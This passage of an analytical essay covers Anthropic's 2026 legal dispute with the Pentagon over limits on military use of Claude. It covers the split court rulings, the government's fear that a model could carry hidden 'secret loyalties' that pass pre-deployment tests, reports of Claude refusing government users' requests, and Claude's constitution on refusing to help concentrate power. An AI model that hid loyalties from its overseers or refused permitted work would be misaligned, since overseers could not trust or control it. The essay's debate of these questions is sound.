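Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, who knows that a keener chemist will take the job if he refuses it. Its refusal kept Claude out of two uses and started a public argument about them, but it didn't stop the military from getting capable AI on its own terms. The limits would have had much more effect if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on them. A group of OpenAI and Google employees did file a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic.

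### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. Lin suspended the government's measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation made under that law, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

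| | Lin's ruling, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No, because the law is about covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract | Yes, because the limits built into Claude could stop it doing what the military needs |
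| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

The different wording of the laws explains some of this, since a company that isn't an adversary can still be "any person". But the judges also gave incompatible accounts of why the government acted. Lin had evidence that is hard to explain otherwise, including Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and Michael's claim in a memo that the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press. The majority could answer that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the trouble began when it refused the term.

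Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reports.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Lin's ruling permanently blocks the other designation, but the government was expected to fight it. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else.

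### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His rhetoric reflects a serious principle of democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but the public has no comparable control over Amodei. If a supplier decides which lawful operations are acceptable, its executives control part of the country's defence policy. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a company that refused to let the military defend an ally.

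Commanders also need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to get one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in operations, but having to phone a supplier for permission during an operation comes fairly close to a veto.

The D.C. Circuit majority gave two more reasons for doubt. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there was a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a current operation overseas. Lin's order makes both sound less alarming. In one case where Claude refused requests, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began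 when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it, but Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". They had dropped their earlier claim that the company could shut Claude down during a battle, after Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. Lin pointed out that the department tests every new model before using it, but Kwon and colleagues' work on secret loyalties suggests that a model can pass such tests and still serve someone else. The fear is therefore reasonable, but it applies to any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

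### The company's case

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. The people who train and test a model know more than its customers about how it fails, and a manufacturer can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic's objection to surveillance needs more defence, since it is partly a political judgement about what the law should forbid.

The company also denied wanting a veto. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions, "not private companies", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That is a good answer as long as other suppliers exist, but if only one company could build a sufficiently capable model, its refusal would in practice be a veto.

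Neither side seemed to want the disputed uses at the time. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that's true, the department would have given up little by accepting the limits. But unlike Parnell's statement, a contract would have bound his successors, at least until it ended.

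The principles on each side are more compatible than they look, because a government can choose its suppliers and a company can choose what to sell. Lin said the department remained free to use another vendor. The harder question is what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Excluding Claude from contractors' military work is defensible, because otherwise the department might come to depend on it without knowing. The ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic is much harder to defend, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

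### What Claude's constitution says about power

The two disputed limits were terms of use, but Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. The reasoning is close to Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse much as a soldier can refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

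The constitution gives Claude three main questions for judging legitimacy:

- Is someone gaining power by a fair process, such as winning an election or making a better product, or by fraud, coercion or getting round the law?
- Will courts, elections, a free press or other checks still apply to that power?
- Are they acting openly, or do they depend on concealment?

Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever the instructions or arguments. This is one of a few absolute limits, and the constitution leaves less extreme cases to Claude's judgement. A lawful military order from an elected government would usually pass all three tests. A secret programme to monitor millions of citizens might fail the last two even if it were legal, so the constitution could lead Claude to refuse something the department's "all lawful uses" term would allow.

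It is unclear how much of this applied to Claude Gov, the set of models for national security customers that the department used. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general models and acknowledged that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Lin says only that some of the commercial model's protections also exist on Claude Gov.

### Who can change the text

Anthropic writes Claude's constitution and can rewrite it. Under the constitution, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say when people with authority over Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic's stated reason is that current laws and norms make it the body responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it has special wisdom. Claude may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. If Claude followed the constitution, it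 would therefore be open about refusing a general's order it thought was wrong. That should reassure the military somewhat, though nobody can be sure that training has produced a model that follows the constitution.

If Anthropic's authority comes from current law, as its justification suggests, Congress could give some of that authority to someone else, and Anthropic would have little ground for complaint. The executive branch has a weaker claim to it, at least over rules about concentrating power, because it is one of the bodies those rules are meant to restrain. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can make a company remove limits from a model or train a different one.

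Anthropic has the same conflict of interest, since the rule covers its own leaders, whom many outsiders don't trust. It could promise to publish any change to the rules on power before training a model on it. Embedded evaluators could then check that the models Anthropic uses internally and those it makes for governments follow the published version. A law could require both steps.

### Where the limits should go

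| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress, with courts interpreting it | It changes slowly, and officials may interpret it in secret |
| Contract | The supplier and the customer together | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Company policy | The company | Commercial or political pressure can wear it down |
| Training | Whoever trains the model | Few people can inspect it, and it may cause refusals nobody intended |

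Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude were weaker than the dispute suggests. They were purely contractual, and the company couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the department had signed the contract and then broken it, Anthropic might never have found out. The limits would still have had some value, because government lawyers read contracts and officials who break them can get into trouble.

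The limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons should probably be set in different ways. Legislatures should decide whether a government may monitor its citizens with AI, and a law would apply to OpenAI's and xAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Whether to allow autonomous weapons depends partly on how reliable the models are, so the answer should change as they improve. A contract could allow this use once a model passes a test that the developer and the military agree on. It makes sense to train models to refuse to help with a coup, because people planning one have already decided to ignore the law.

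Until Congress acts, a supplier's contract may be the only limit there is. That is a fair defence of what Anthropic did, but a limit set by contract disappears when the customer changes supplier.

### Staff who refuse

If Anthropic may refuse work on grounds of conscience, its staff should arguably be able to do the same. Someone who trains models might be the last person able to stop an executive from building a secret loyalty into a model, or a government from ordering a censored version. But an employee with a veto could also block a necessary security fix, or oppose a legitimate rule for political reasons. A sensible compromise would let employees leave a project without losing pay or rank and take their objection to the board or an outside evaluator, but not let them stop the project by themselves.

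Anthropic won before Lin partly because the First Amendment protects speech from government retaliation. The amendment doesn't restrict private employers, so it wouldn't protect an Anthropic employee from Anthropic, and most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. Protection for staff therefore has to come from legislation or their contracts. AI companies could already give staff a contractual right to refuse work, and publish how often they use it.

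The dispute may lead cautious AI companies to discourage their staff from asking what customers do with the companies' models. Michael's memo cited the executive's question about the overseas operation as a reason to distrust Anthropic. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's measures could "chill open deliberation" among the people who understand the technology best.

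### Principles or interests?

There is some good evidence that Anthropic acted on principle. It had imposed the two limits for about two years before they did it serious harm, and Hegseth had told it what would happen if it refused. Its private conduct also matched its public statements. In emails that the government filed on the public docket as part of its record of the dispute, Amodei gives the department much the same reasons he gave everyone else. The leaked memo was far ruder about the department and OpenAI, but it made the same point about holding to the limits. This fits Oliver Habryka's definition of integrity quite well.

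The refusal may have served Anthropic's interests too. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI and could have lost many of them by giving in. The government's lawyers also noted that its valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin answered that her own injunction had held off the damage, which is true, but the rise still makes the refusal look less like a sacrifice. Anthropic had also dropped most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. Some of those may have been unimportant, but Anthropic later became famous for the limits it kept, so keeping them was convenient as well as brave.

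Organisations could make such cases easier to judge by saying in advance which limits they won't give up and what would change their minds. They could also let an independent auditor read the final contract and confirm that it contains no private exceptions. If Michael and Amodei had reached a deal in March, outsiders would have needed its exact wording to tell whether it kept the limits. The most convincing evidence would be a refusal that cost Anthropic money and won it no admirers, but outsiders are unlikely to hear about many such refusals.

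### How central was alignment?

This case gives limited support to Richard Ngo's prediction that alignment will be central to struggles over power. He made the prediction after the dispute had begun, so he didn't forecast the dispute itself. The dispute was also mainly about contract terms and public criticism. Anthropic hadn't trained Claude Gov to enforce the two limits, as far as the court records show, and the military could have broken them without defeating any alignment method.

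But alignment became more important once the case reached the appeals court. The D.C. Circuit majority began its reasoning with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and described the constitution as one of them. The trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling expands what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, a developer that publishes its model's values will be easier to accuse than one that trains in similar values without publishing them, because the government can use the published values as evidence.
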